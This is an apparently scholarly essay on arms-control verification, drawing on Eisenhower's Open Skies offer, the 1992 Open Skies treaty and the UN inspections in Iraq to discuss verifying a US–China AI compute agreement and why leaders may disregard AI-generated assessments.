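In the earlier example, better analysis could prevent a deal. A deal is possible if inspections leak 0.1 for every 10 points of detection, but it fails if better analysis doubles the leakage to 0.2. The same analysis would probably also help the monitoring state interpret its own satellite images. If that raised the detection it could achieve without inspectors from 20 to 30 percent, a deal would again be possible, at detection levels between 47 and 56 percent. If it raised detection without inspectors above 43 percent, the states would not need inspectors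 at all.

Daley is right that a better monitor can make agreement harder, but it does not have to. The result depends on whether AI improves detection from outside faster than it increases how much inspections reveal. Large data centres are the most hopeful case, because outside observers can already see much of them.

### Proving compliance and little else

Advocates of verification reply that a well-designed system need not reveal so much. During the negotiations that led to the 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections at almost any missile site at any time. Coe and Vaynman report that American officials eventually decided they could not accept such inspections at their own sites. The negotiators later agreed on narrower inspections. At a missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned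 type without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles made there. Both governments knew this might miss some violations but judged it good enough.

Designers of AI verification want to do the same with computing. Each chip would keep a record of its use that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. The operator would combine the records and produce a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. Inspectors would learn that no training run had exceeded the limit, but nothing about the data or the design of the model. A chip could also refuse to take part in a forbidden run, and the operator would then need to disclose even less.

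Some techniques for limiting what verification reveals already work. Daley accepts that, under stated assumptions, a well-specified zero-knowledge proof can limit what the exchange itself reveals. He also cites recent research that measured and reduced information leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks, though not in a whole agreement.

A complete system for monitoring a country's AI chips exists only as a design, and Baker and colleagues doubt that its hardware could yet withstand a determined state. Using several methods together would help, because no single check would have to be very intrusive. Three independent checks that each detected 30 percent of violations would together detect about 66 percent. The figure would be lower if the same trick defeated all three, as hiding a whole data centre might. Several narrow reports may also reveal more together than any one does alone.

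Even a finished verification system would require trust. A proof about declared chips does not cover undeclared ones, so someone would still have to count those. China would need to trust that an American-designed chip could not secretly spy on it or be switched off remotely, and the United States would have the same worry about Chinese monitoring equipment. Both would have to trust whoever judged ambiguous evidence. Coe and Vaynman suggest giving full access to a neutral monitor that reports only whether a state is complying, but a rival may infiltrate the monitor, as the United States reportedly did with the United Nations inspectors in Iraq. With Forethought's confidential AI auditor, the inspected organisation would similarly need proof that the auditor had deleted its copy of the data.

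Daley proposes that experts from both countries test how well monitoring systems detect violations and how much other information they leak, including what a rival could learn by asking many questions and combining the answers with other data. The inspected state should also be able to check what the monitors collected and kept. These safeguards cannot control what intelligence agencies learn from their own sources, but joint tests would give both governments an estimate of how much an inspection reveals. Without that estimate, they would have to guess, and would probably assume the worst.

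## Open Skies: refused in 1955, agreed in 1992, abandoned by both powers

At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's planes photograph their territory. The Soviet Union refused, and Coe and Vaynman treat the refusal as an example of the transparency-security trade-off. In 1992 the United States and Russia signed a treaty that allowed such flights, and both have since left it.

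### The offer and the refusal

Eisenhower (1955), in *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, proposed that each country give the other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" and let it take as many aerial photographs as it liked and carry them home to study. He presented this as a guard against surprise attack. Arms reductions would follow once the two sides had tested a reliable system of inspection.

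The Soviet Union had far more secrets to lose. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* (1956) pointed out that anyone could photograph 99 percent of the United States from a hired private plane, and assumed that the Soviets had already done so. American photographs of the Soviet Union were patchy, because Soviet defences shot down planes that flew far past the border, and camera balloons drifted with the wind. In *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*, a secret message drafted the day before the offer, Dulles (1955) reported that military advisers expected the United States to learn more than the Soviets would.

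Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, rejected the proposal at a buffet that evening. *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (Bohlen, 1955), written by an American diplomat, describes his reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said the flights would only help intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they already had, and would leave both sides' weapons in place. Eisenhower told Marshal Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, that during the war Zhukov would have paid a great many rubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime, and Eisenhower replied that in peacetime the same knowledge would reassure both sides.

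In public the Soviet government gave other reasons. On 4 August the premier, Nikolai Bulganin, said that both countries were so large they could hide anything from a camera, and that the plan left out bases in other countries. He claimed that Soviet leaders had privately told the Americans that photography would not work, but Bohlen's record of the buffet contains no such argument. The United States soon offered to include both sides' overseas bases, but Moscow still refused. By winter Soviet officials were saying that the flights would help the American air force pick targets. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said Moscow would consider aerial photography in the final stage of disarmament. Air & Space Forces Magazine took this as another refusal, since that stage included abolishing atomic weapons, which both governments had admitted nobody could enforce.

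Khrushchev's son Sergei gives a different explanation in *The Day We Shot Down the U-2*. He writes that his father feared the West might be tempted into a nuclear attack if it learned how weak the Soviet Union was. Eisenhower had given Khrushchev a brochure of sample photographs taken from six miles up, including one of a man in a lounge chair reading a newspaper. These pictures convinced him to keep American planes out. Better monitoring made the inspected side less willing to agree, as Daley warns it may with AI.

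This is a son's recollection and may flatter his father, but it fits the conversation at the buffet, where Khrushchev objected to the flights as spying. If he is right, the flights would have corrected a Western mistake that the Soviet leadership was relying on for protection. Air & Space Forces Magazine suggested another possible motive, that Moscow did not want the West to photograph its forced-labour camps.

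### Did Washington expect a refusal?

Some evidence suggests that the offer was sincere. Khrushchev told Eisenhower he believed Eisenhower meant it. The State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference* traces the idea to a panel of advisers that met at Quantico, Virginia, in June and recommended in its report free overflights and mutual inspection of military sites. *The 1955 Proposal and its Current Revival*, a study of *Open Skies*, says the offer was meant to test whether Moscow was serious about disarmament and to lift the secrecy around its armed forces.

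Dulles was also thinking about publicity. He wrote in his telegram that the offer might look "spectacular" and could take away the advantage Moscow got from its "ban the bomb" slogan. He wanted it to seem spontaneous, so the Americans planned to give Britain and France almost no warning, while Washington quietly arranged for leading members of Congress to welcome it. The American diplomat Livingston Merchant attended the delegation's meeting the evening before. In his account, which the State Department's *July 20, 1955* reproduces, nobody argued against the proposal, and the most serious debate was about whether to present it alone or as part of a longer speech. Neither document says that the Americans expected a refusal, although Eisenhower reportedly told an interviewer years later that he had been sure of one.

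The United States had made an offer of that kind in 1952, when it proposed limiting American, Soviet and Chinese forces to between 1 million and 1.5 million men each. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it believed the communists would never agree. In May 1955 Moscow accepted those limits. The Americans then backed away, because with so few men they would have had to abandon or strip their overseas bases. When they asked for aerial inspection first and reductions later, the Soviets accused them of wanting control without disarmament, and the British and French governments partly agreed.

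The offer could have been sincere even if Eisenhower expected Moscow to turn it down, because the United States would gain military information if the Soviets accepted and public sympathy if they refused. But it was a poor test of Soviet intentions, because even a Soviet government that wanted only to be safe from attack had good reason to reject an exchange in which it gave up much more than it received.

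Moscow was more willing to open other territory. The New Zealand Press Association's *RUSSIA CALLS FOR NEW ARMS TALKS* reported that in November 1956 Moscow proposed aerial photography up to 500 miles on either side of the line dividing Europe. That zone took in NATO's main forces but only the western edge of the Soviet Union, and none of the United States. That summer, the American delegate at the United Nations had hinted that flights could begin over a token part of each country. Neither idea led to an agreement. Moscow made its proposal two weeks after Soviet tanks had crushed an uprising in Hungary, so terrible relations did not stop it from offering some inspection, though it too may have been playing to the public.

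### Pictures without permission

The United States was preparing to photograph the Soviet Union whether or not Moscow agreed. A list of documents from the Eisenhower Library shows that in November 1954 the president authorised thirty U-2s, spy planes designed to fly above the reach of Soviet defences. By June 1955 the air force was also planning to send camera balloons over the Soviet bloc, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

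A U-2 first crossed the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956, less than a year after the Geneva offer. Khrushchev attended the American embassy's Independence Day reception that day and, his son writes, joked with the guests while fuming inside. Moscow protested, and Eisenhower ordered that no more flights take place without his personal permission, though he continued to approve a few. On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down the plane on the 24th mission, and later that month Khrushchev walked out of a summit in Paris that was supposed to deal mainly with disarmament.

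The U-2 flights gave Washington much of the information it had asked for at Geneva, including photographs that later helped correct its estimates of Soviet missiles, but gave Moscow nothing in return. Khrushchev first worried that the plane might be carrying an atomic bomb, until the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev explained that it could lift little more than a camera. He also felt that the Americans were laughing at his helplessness, and pressed his designers for fighters and missiles that could reach the U-2. Under an Open Skies agreement, Soviet planes would have flown over the United States as well, and neither side would have had to guess what an approaching aircraft was carrying.

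The State Department's *Memorandum for the Files*, written after the Paris summit failed, records that Khrushchev still insisted that inspection had to wait until disarmament was complete.

### The 1992 treaty

President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in May 1989 and extended it to the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. Soviet negotiators at first wanted to keep some areas closed. They dropped that demand after hardliners failed to seize power in August 1991. The countries signed the Treaty on Open Skies in Helsinki in March 1992, after Russia had taken the Soviet Union's place.

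By 1992 relations had improved enormously, but overflights had also become less dangerous. Each side's satellites had been photographing the other for about three decades, and American inspectors had been visiting Soviet missile bases since 1988, so Russia had far less left to hide than Khrushchev had in 1955. The treaty's terms were also more careful than those of the 1955 proposal.

| | 1955 proposal | 1992 treaty |
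|---|---|---|
| Countries | The United States and the Soviet Union | 34 members at its largest |
| Number of flights | No stated limit | A yearly quota for each country |
| Cameras and other sensors | No stated limit | Agreed types with a maximum sharpness |
| Who receives the pictures | The country that takes them | Both countries, and any other member that pays for a copy |
| Military blueprints | Exchanged in full | Not covered |

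The number of observation flights a country had to accept each year depended largely on its size. The limit was 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, and two for Portugal. Countries gave 72 hours' notice of a flight. The host could ask for route changes for flight safety, but it could not close an area to protect military secrets.

The inspected country's experts could examine the aircraft and its sensors before the flight, and its officials flew on board. These checks gave the country what Vaynman calls demonstrable control over what the cameras collected. The best photographs could show details about 30 centimetres across, enough to tell a tank from a truck but less detail than the best spy satellites could capture.

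The treaty could not take effect until Russia ratified it, which it did only in 2001. It entered into force on 1 January 2002, and its members had made more than 1,500 flights by 2020.

### How the two powers left

The disputes that weakened the treaty concerned small areas. After its war with Georgia in 2008, Russia recognised two breakaway Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states. The treaty bars flights within 10 kilometres of the border of a non-member country, and Russia applied this rule to its border with the two regions. Nearly every other member regarded them as part of Georgia, which belongs to the treaty, and rejected the restriction. In 2012 Georgia stopped accepting Russian flights. The quarrel later prevented the members from agreeing on quotas for 2018, and they made no regular flights that year.

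Kaliningrad is a heavily armed piece of Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. In 2014 Russia limited flights over it to 500 kilometres, after a long Polish flight that Russia said had disrupted civilian air traffic. The United States called the limit a violation and responded by restricting the length of Russian flights over Hawaii and ending overnight stays for Russian crews at two American air bases. In September 2019 Russia also refused to let an American and Canadian flight pass over a large military exercise.

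The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 that it would leave the treaty, and the withdrawal took effect that November. The administration cited these disputes and said Russia appeared to be using the photographs to choose American and European infrastructure to target. Soviet officials had made almost the same complaint about Eisenhower's plan in 1955.

Russia then asked the remaining members to promise not to share pictures of its territory with the United States. It left in December 2021, saying it had not received adequate guarantees. President Biden had decided earlier that year not to rejoin. The treaty still binds the other 32 members, but 28 of them now belong to NATO, and it no longer allows them observation flights over Russia.

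### Did the flights build trust?

Skeptics can argue from this history that aerial inspection reflected trust more than it created it. Moscow rejected the flights during the Cold War and accepted them after it ended. The United States and Russia then abandoned them as hostility returned, although the cameras still worked. The flights continued for nearly two decades but did not prevent Russia's war with Georgia or its seizure of Crimea in 2014.

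The timing fits this argument only loosely. Russia ratified the treaty in 2001, after relations had already cooled over NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. The flights also continued for six years after Russia seized Crimea, so they could continue despite a good deal of distrust. Hungary and Romania agreed in 1991 to let each other make four flights a year, even though they were quarrelling over the treatment of Romania's Hungarian minority. Because better relations, satellites and narrower terms all came before the 1992 agreement, the case cannot show which mattered most. Coe and Vaynman would expect satellites and narrower terms to help even if the rivals still distrusted each other.

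Defenders of the treaty also have an explanation for the withdrawals that does not depend on trust. The two large powers lost little information by leaving, because by 2020 their satellites could photograph most of what the flights could. Many smaller members had no such satellites. The flights gave them pictures that every member could obtain and discuss openly, whereas Washington kept many of its best satellite images secret. Germany had just equipped an Airbus for the flights when the United States announced its departure. Ten European governments, including France and Germany, publicly regretted the decision and said they would keep applying the treaty.

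Satellites also made the treaty less useful as a source of warning. When Russian troops gathered around Ukraine in the winter of 2021–22, just after Russia left the treaty, private companies photographed them from space and newspapers printed the pictures, but Russia still invaded. More treaty flights could hardly have made the build-up more visible, and they would not have changed what the Russian government wanted.

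Satellites would be a poorer substitute for an AI agreement that let inspectors check what a data centre's chips are computing than they were for Open Skies. A power that left such an agreement would lose information it could not easily get another way, so it would have a reason to stay that neither Washington nor Moscow had in 2020.

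## Iraq: inspections that did not prevent a war

The inspectors whom the United Nations sent to Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War had the right to enter any building and read the files inside, whereas Open Skies planes could only photograph a country from above. By the late 1990s Iraq no longer had active nuclear, biological or chemical weapons programmes, and inspectors who returned in November 2002 found no sign that it had revived them. The United States still invaded in March 2003, giving such weapons as its main reason.

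### From the ceasefire to the invasion

In Resolution 687 of 3 April 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was responsible for the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), for the rest. Trade sanctions would continue in the meantime. In a lecture, *Cheaters Dilemma* (2023), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer points out that disarmament did not automatically end the sanctions. The Council, many of whose members had just fought Iraq, would decide when Iraq had done enough.

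Iraq's weapons scientists wanted to declare everything, because they doubted they could hide programmes with thousands of employees. But Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who oversaw the weapons programmes, decided that Iraq would declare only what foreigners already knew. Inspectors soon photographed a convoy of 85 trucks carrying equipment that had no use outside a nuclear weapons programme. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) reconstructs Iraq's reasoning from recordings of Saddam's meetings, which American-led forces captured in 2003. Its chapter on Iraq, *Sanctions with Inspectors*, explains that in 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed most of the weapons and equipment it had not declared, along with records that could have proved the destruction.

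UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent. It took four years to uncover the biological programme. In July 1995 Iraq admitted the programme had existed but denied putting germs into weapons. On 7 August Kamel fled to Jordan, where he told inspectors about biological warheads and a rushed attempt to build an atomic bomb in 1990. Iraq quickly admitted everything it thought he knew, and an Iraqi security officer directed the inspectors to boxes of documents in a henhouse on Kamel's farm. Kamel also said that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. This was true, but his statement did not become public until early 2003.

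Iraq stopped cooperating with most inspections in August 1998. The inspectors left on 16 December, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Iraq then kept UN weapons inspectors out for almost four years, until September 2002, when Saddam agreed under threat of war to let them back.

UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, started work on 27 November 2002 and carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before withdrawing on 18 March 2003. Its head, Hans Blix, complained in January that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament. By 7 March Iraq was cooperating more and destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range, and Blix said the remaining work would take months. The same day Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported that three months of inspections had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. He also said documents describing an Iraqi attempt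 to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. Ten days later President George W. Bush gave Saddam and his sons 48 hours to leave the country, and the invasion began on 20 March.

The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, then searched the country and questioned captured officials. Its main report, which Charles Duelfer delivered in autumn 2004, found no stockpiles of banned weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman's summary, Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

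### What the inspectors could not prove

By March 2003 the inspectors had a strong case that Iraq was not making nuclear weapons, which require large plants and unusual materials. They knew less about chemical and biological weapons. An Iraqi air force document suggested that Iraq had used 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it claimed, and Blix estimated that the missing bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent. Iraq said it had made 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed it all in 1991, but had no convincing evidence of the destruction. Blix said of these missing items, "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist," but he also said he could not exclude the possibility.

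More inspections would not necessarily have closed these gaps. Inspectors could dig up fragments of bombs and test soil for anthrax, but without the records they could not be sure how much Iraq had destroyed. In December 2002 the Washington Institute, a think tank that studies the Middle East, warned that the new inspections would probably take years and might reach ambiguous conclusions.

When inspectors find no hidden programme, that is evidence that none exists, and the evidence is stronger if they were likely to find one that did exist. Suppose a government starts out 90 percent sure that a rival has a hidden programme. The table shows how sure it should be after several months of inspections that find nothing, if inspectors have a separate chance each month of finding a programme that exists.

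| Months without a discovery | Inspectors have a 30% chance each month | Inspectors have a 5% chance each month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 89% |
| 12 | 11% | 83% |
| 20 | 0.7% | 76% |

A government that thinks its rival is very good at hiding things learns little from a clean report. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on the official US commission on the intelligence failure, write that American intelligence agencies were in roughly this position. The agencies had little direct evidence of current weapons programmes in 2002, but Iraq had hidden so much before that the lack of evidence did not surprise them.

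### Saddam's fear of the inspectors

Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq could in principle have proved its innocence by letting inspectors watch every possible site continuously, which would have cost far less than a war. Iraq refused that much access because the transparency would have reduced its security. The United States was trying to help Saddam's domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

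Saddam relied for his safety on the same sites that inspectors most needed to see. The agency responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also handled his personal security, and his palaces were large enough to conceal serious weapons work. Almost every inspection that Iraq obstructed involved sites like these. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, although some intelligence analysts suggested that Iraq might also be protecting the regime.

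If Coe and Vaynman are right, better information would have prevented the war, provided inspectors could have obtained it without exposing Saddam to his enemies. Washington might also have been less suspicious if it had understood why he was obstructing the inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman's main evidence that thorough inspection was possible is the work of the Iraq Survey Group. But the Group worked after the invasion, when there was no regime left to protect and Iraq's leading officials were in custody, and it still took more than a year. Their explanation also fits the 1990s better than the last months before the war, when Iraq let inspectors into presidential palaces and the United States invaded anyway. They also assume that verified disarmament would have satisfied Washington, but Pauly quotes Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, rejecting the view that sanctions should end if Iraq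 met its obligations on weapons of mass destruction.

### The cheater's dilemma

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes the choice Iraq's leaders faced from 1991 onwards. The Security Council was unlikely to lift the sanctions if they revealed more about their weapons, and would not lift them if they kept denying everything. Because Iraq's first declaration was false, every true statement it made later was also an admission that it had lied.

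According to Pauly, the CIA concluded in 2004 that Iraq's revelations of August 1995 were a genuine attempt to come clean, and that Iraq had ended its major efforts at concealment that year. But some of what Iraq revealed was worse than anyone had suspected, and Western governments became more convinced that it was a skilled deceiver. In October 1991 the CIA had judged that Iraq was hiding things mainly to keep its options open, and much less because it feared the consequences of past violations. Braut-Hegghammer thinks this judgement was sensible at the time, but finds that nobody seriously reconsidered it as Iraq's behaviour changed.

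Iraq also had trouble carrying out its own decisions. When Saddam finally ordered full cooperation, ministers spent hours pleading with their staff to obey. Some officials hid valuable documents in their gardens, hoping to profit from them or expecting the regime to fall. Even some senior officials did not believe Saddam when he told them there were no weapons. American investigators later reported that Iraqi staff had dumped anthrax near one of his palaces in 1991 and had been too frightened to say so.

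Pauly thinks this account blames Iraq too much. He argues that a threat works only if its target believes that giving in will end the punishment, and Saddam had little reason to believe it. In August 1991 Saddam told his advisers that he had handed over everything and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. He later said that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, agreed in retrospect that lifting the sanctions would have been too politically damaging for American leaders.

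There is also a popular theory that Saddam stayed vague about his weapons to deter Iran and his enemies at home. Lake (2010), in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, gives some weight to Saddam's difficulty in signaling to several audiences at once. Pauly finds no new support for the theory in the Iraqi records, which show that officials worried mainly about being punished for what they had already done.

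The cheater's dilemma is mixed evidence for the value of information. Pauly finds that Iraq usually admitted what it thought its opponents already knew, so better intelligence produced more honest declarations. A full account in 1991, with inspectors watching the destruction of the weapons, might have removed many of the doubts that remained in 2003. But by late 2002, Iraq could no longer correct the record without giving its opponents another reason to distrust it, and Braut-Hegghammer argues that new admissions of past deception would have strengthened the case for war.

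### A small chance of a large shift in power

Even a complete account of the past would not have guaranteed that Iraq would stay disarmed. Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, defend the theory of their article *Known Unknowns*, which combines this commitment problem with uncertainty. They argue that a state that could always see a rival begin to arm would never have to fight, because its threat to attack would deter the rival from starting. War becomes possible when the state might miss the start of a weapons programme, and more likely as the expected shift in power grows relative to the losses a preventive war would bring.

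In Debs and Monteiro's account, the attacks of 11 September 2001 made the Bush administration doubt that intelligence agencies would detect threats in time, and fear that Iraq might give a nuclear weapon to terrorists. The administration expected to defeat Iraq with relatively small losses. North Korea actually had a nuclear weapons programme, but preventive war made less sense there because its conventional forces could have done terrible damage to the United States and its allies.

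Suppose a nuclear-armed Iraq would have cost the United States 100 times as much as a war, and a war was certain to prevent it. Attacking would then seem worthwhile whenever the chance of Iraq getting the bomb was above 1 percent. If inspectors had a 30 percent chance each month of finding a hidden programme, a government that began 90 percent sure there was one would need 20 months of clean inspections to fall below 1 percent. If the inspectors' chance was only 5 percent, it would need 11 years, but UNMOVIC had less than four months.

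Lake objected that uncertainty could not have been the problem, because the administration was absolutely convinced Iraq was developing these weapons. Debs and Monteiro replied that officials were unsure whether Saddam was arming and could not rule it out. They accepted that the administration demanded an exceptionally high standard of proof.

By their reasoning, perfect information would have prevented the war, but no inspection in 2003 could have supplied it. Washington also needed to know that it would detect any programme Iraq started later. Iraq had kept the expertise to rebuild and had already shut inspectors out once, and the Duelfer report's findings about Saddam's plans suggest that the fear of a later programme had some basis. Permanent monitoring, backed by a threat of force, might have come close to what Washington needed. Iraq had accepted long-term monitoring in November 1993,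 but the United States would have had to keep up the threat for years.

Better information about the war might have mattered more than better information about the weapons. If the administration had expected the invasion to cost ten times as much, the threshold in the example would have risen from 1 to 10 percent. Lake notes that bargaining theory leaves out the cost of governing a defeated country. *Washington Monthly* made a related criticism, that Debs and Monteiro's theory does not clearly explain why the United States planned to occupy and democratise Iraq.

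### If Washington wanted a new government

Lake thinks private information was not an important obstacle, because leaders in both Washington and Baghdad deceived themselves. In his view, the Bush administration believed from the start that Saddam was uniquely evil, so no Iraqi promise could seem credible.

There is good evidence that Washington wanted more than disarmament. Removing Saddam had been official American policy since the Iraq Liberation Act of 1998, according to RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 1*. British minutes from July 2002 record the head of MI6 reporting from Washington that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". Bush's final ultimatum demanded that Saddam leave, so no new declaration of weapons would have satisfied it.

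Scholars still disagree about how much the weapons mattered. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides them into a security school, which stresses fear of Iraq's weapons and its links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which stresses the desire to preserve and extend American dominance and spread liberal democracy. If the hegemony school is right, the two governments were in deadlock. Proof that Iraq had disarmed would have removed one argument for the war, but the United States would still have had its reason to invade.

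The official inquiries support only part of this explanation. The American commission on the intelligence failure reported in 2005 that the agencies had been wrong in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons, but it found no evidence that political pressure had changed those judgements. It was not authorised to examine how political leaders used the intelligence. In 2016 Britain's Chilcot inquiry concluded that the British government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty and had gone to war before exhausting the peaceful options.

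Better information would probably not have changed what Bush wanted, but it could have made the war harder to start. The administration cited the alleged weapons to win votes in Congress in October 2002 and to keep British support. If it had frankly admitted that year how thin the evidence was, it might have lost some of those votes and some of that support. ElBaradei's findings came five months after Congress voted.

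These explanations are compatible. The cheater's dilemma and Saddam's fear of the inspectors help explain why doubts about Iraq lasted until 2002. The fear of a future Iraqi bomb and the wish to remove Saddam help explain why the United States responded to those doubts by invading.

### What verification achieved

Defenders of verification can point out that the inspectors were right. Pauly calls Iraq a case of successful nonproliferation, because coercion led Saddam to destroy his banned weapons and accept continuous monitoring. According to Pauly, Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would probably have acquired nuclear weapons in the 1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. The IAEA was inspecting Iraq before 1991 but missed the secret programme. It later adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives its inspectors much more access in the many countries that apply it.

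The reports of early 2003 also gave some governments grounds to oppose the war. France, Germany and Russia wanted the inspections to continue and refused to support an invasion. They too had suspected that Iraq might still have banned weapons, and they had heard the same reports from Blix and ElBaradei as the United States. But they were willing to accept more uncertainty, and they disagreed with it about what a war would achieve. The inspectors had established most of the important facts, but their findings could not determine how much risk a government should accept.

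### Looking for a secret AI programme

A country accused of running a secret AI programme might have the same difficulty proving it had none. Coe and Vaynman contrast producing nuclear material, which happens slowly in a few large plants, with turning it into a bomb, which a state can do quickly and disguise as ordinary explosives testing. A very large data centre is hard to hide, as a nuclear material plant is, so inspectors might build a strong case that a country has no undeclared ones. Their case that it has no hidden copy of a forbidden model would be much weaker.

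Like Iraq, which destroyed weapons without recording it, a company that scraps chips or deletes a forbidden AI model without witnesses may be unable to prove later that it did so. Inspectors could verify the destruction of chips more easily if they tracked them from the factory and watched them being destroyed, but no witness could rule out another copy of a deleted model. The cheater's dilemma also suggests that an agreement should let members correct early declarations without immediate punishment. Otherwise, members that lied at first will have good reason to keep lying.

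The comparison has limits, because Iraq was a weak, defeated state facing a superpower. Thomas Pickering, the American ambassador who oversaw the drafting of Resolution 687, said the resolution treated Iraq as having no sovereign right to resist. Neither the United States nor China would give the other's inspectors such freedom, so an AI agreement would leave more doubt about compliance.

War over such a doubt is much less likely, because a preventive attack on a nuclear power could be catastrophic for the attacker. But speeding up one's own AI development costs far less than a war, so a suspicion too weak to justify an invasion could still restart a race.

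## Why leaders may not accept or act on AI-generated assessments

In early 2003, the governments on the UN Security Council all heard the same findings from the inspectors in Iraq and drew opposite conclusions. Leaders could do the same with an AI system's forecasts of the dangers of a race or its reports on a rival's conduct. There are four ways these assessments might fail to influence them.

- Leaders never ask for the assessment. A government that has decided to win may not want an official estimate of the risk on file.
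- Leaders receive the assessment but do not believe it, because they think the system is wrong or that someone has tampered with it.
- Leaders believe the assessment but think it is beside the point. A president may accept that racing is dangerous and still regard a Chinese victory as the greater danger.
- Leaders believe the assessment and think it matters, but acting on it would cost them too much, perhaps because they would have to abandon a policy they have defended in public.

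More accurate forecasts mainly help with disbelief, which is one of these four obstacles. If an assessment had an 80 percent chance of getting past each obstacle, independently of the others, it would lead to action about 41 percent of the time. If leaders believed every assessment they received, that figure would rise only to 51 percent.

### Lessons from human intelligence

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that leaders make most of the worst mistakes in major intelligence failures, often by dismissing a correct estimate. Analysts make some of these mistakes and the people who collect information seldom do, so most major failures do not come from missing facts. Betts doubted that reforms would help much, because leaders have no time to hear several competing analyses of every question, and analysts who always describe the worst case raise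 so many alarms that people stop listening.

Jervis argued in *Why Intelligence and Policymakers Clash* (2010) that leaders may not accept or act on intelligence partly because they need confidence and political support to carry out a policy, while good analysts point out doubts and alternatives. A president trying to win over Congress gains little from a report on how the plan could fail. According to *The Limits of Intelligence*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of the article, Jervis thought presidents of every political persuasion had this difficulty, and that Iraq was only the latest example.

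Leaders may also press analysts to change their conclusions. In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), Joshua Rovner argued that this is most likely when leaders have publicly committed themselves to a policy and face strong opposition at home. Two of his examples come from the Vietnam War. In June 1964, CIA analysts doubted a main argument for fighting, that losing South Vietnam and Laos would quickly lead to the loss of the rest of Southeast Asia. President Johnson had not yet committed himself so heavily, and his administration simply ignored the analysts. By 1967, it was telling the public that the United States was winning. CIA analysts concluded that enemy forces were far larger than the military's figure of just under 300,000, but the agency's director eventually accepted an estimate that left out part-time militia.

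A government that has told voters it must win the AI race is in much the same position as the Johnson administration was in 1967. It could also pressure an AI adviser more quietly, by changing the system's instructions or repeating the question until it got a convenient answer.

Even without such pressure, leaders and their intelligence agencies rely on different evidence. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied how Britain judged Nazi Germany's intentions and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union's. She presented her research in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), which draws on 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and in her book *Knowing the Adversary* (2014). She found that leaders gave great weight to personal meetings and other vivid experiences, and sometimes ignored actions that an insincere rival would have found hard to fake.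 Intelligence agencies paid more attention to military strength, which they could measure.

Leaders who trusted their personal impressions over intelligence reports were sometimes wrong and sometimes right. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, met Hitler in September 1938 and came away thinking he would keep his word. Reagan's meetings with Gorbachev helped convince him that Soviet aims were changing, while American intelligence agencies were still concentrating on Soviet weapons. An AI-generated assessment based on satellite images, chip sales and scientific papers would resemble the agency reports that these leaders tended to pass over.

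### Stalin and the warnings of June 1941

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, less than two years after the two countries signed a non-aggression pact. Stalin had received warnings for months. American officials told the Soviet ambassador in March that Germany was planning an attack, and Churchill sent a warning in April. Soviet spies in Berlin and Tokyo reported the preparations, and German planes repeatedly crossed the border to take photographs.

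Stalin had some reason to doubt warnings of a German invasion. Britain was fighting Germany almost alone and would benefit if the Soviet Union joined the war, so he suspected Churchill of trying to drag him in. Germany spread the story that its troops in the east were preparing to invade Britain. Some warnings gave dates in the spring that passed without an attack, partly because Hitler had postponed the invasion from mid-May. On 17 June the head of Soviet state security forwarded a report from a source in the German air force that preparations for the attack were complete. Stalin wrote an obscene reply and called the source a "disinformer".

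Stalin knew that a large German army was gathering on his border. But he expected Hitler to defeat Britain before starting another war, and thought the troops might be there to back up a demand for territory or supplies. He also worried that mobilising his army, which was in the middle of a reorganisation, would provoke the attack he wanted to delay. In mid-June 1941 his two most senior commanders asked to put the border troops on alert, and he refused. He finally approved an alert on the night of 21 June, but it reached many units too late.

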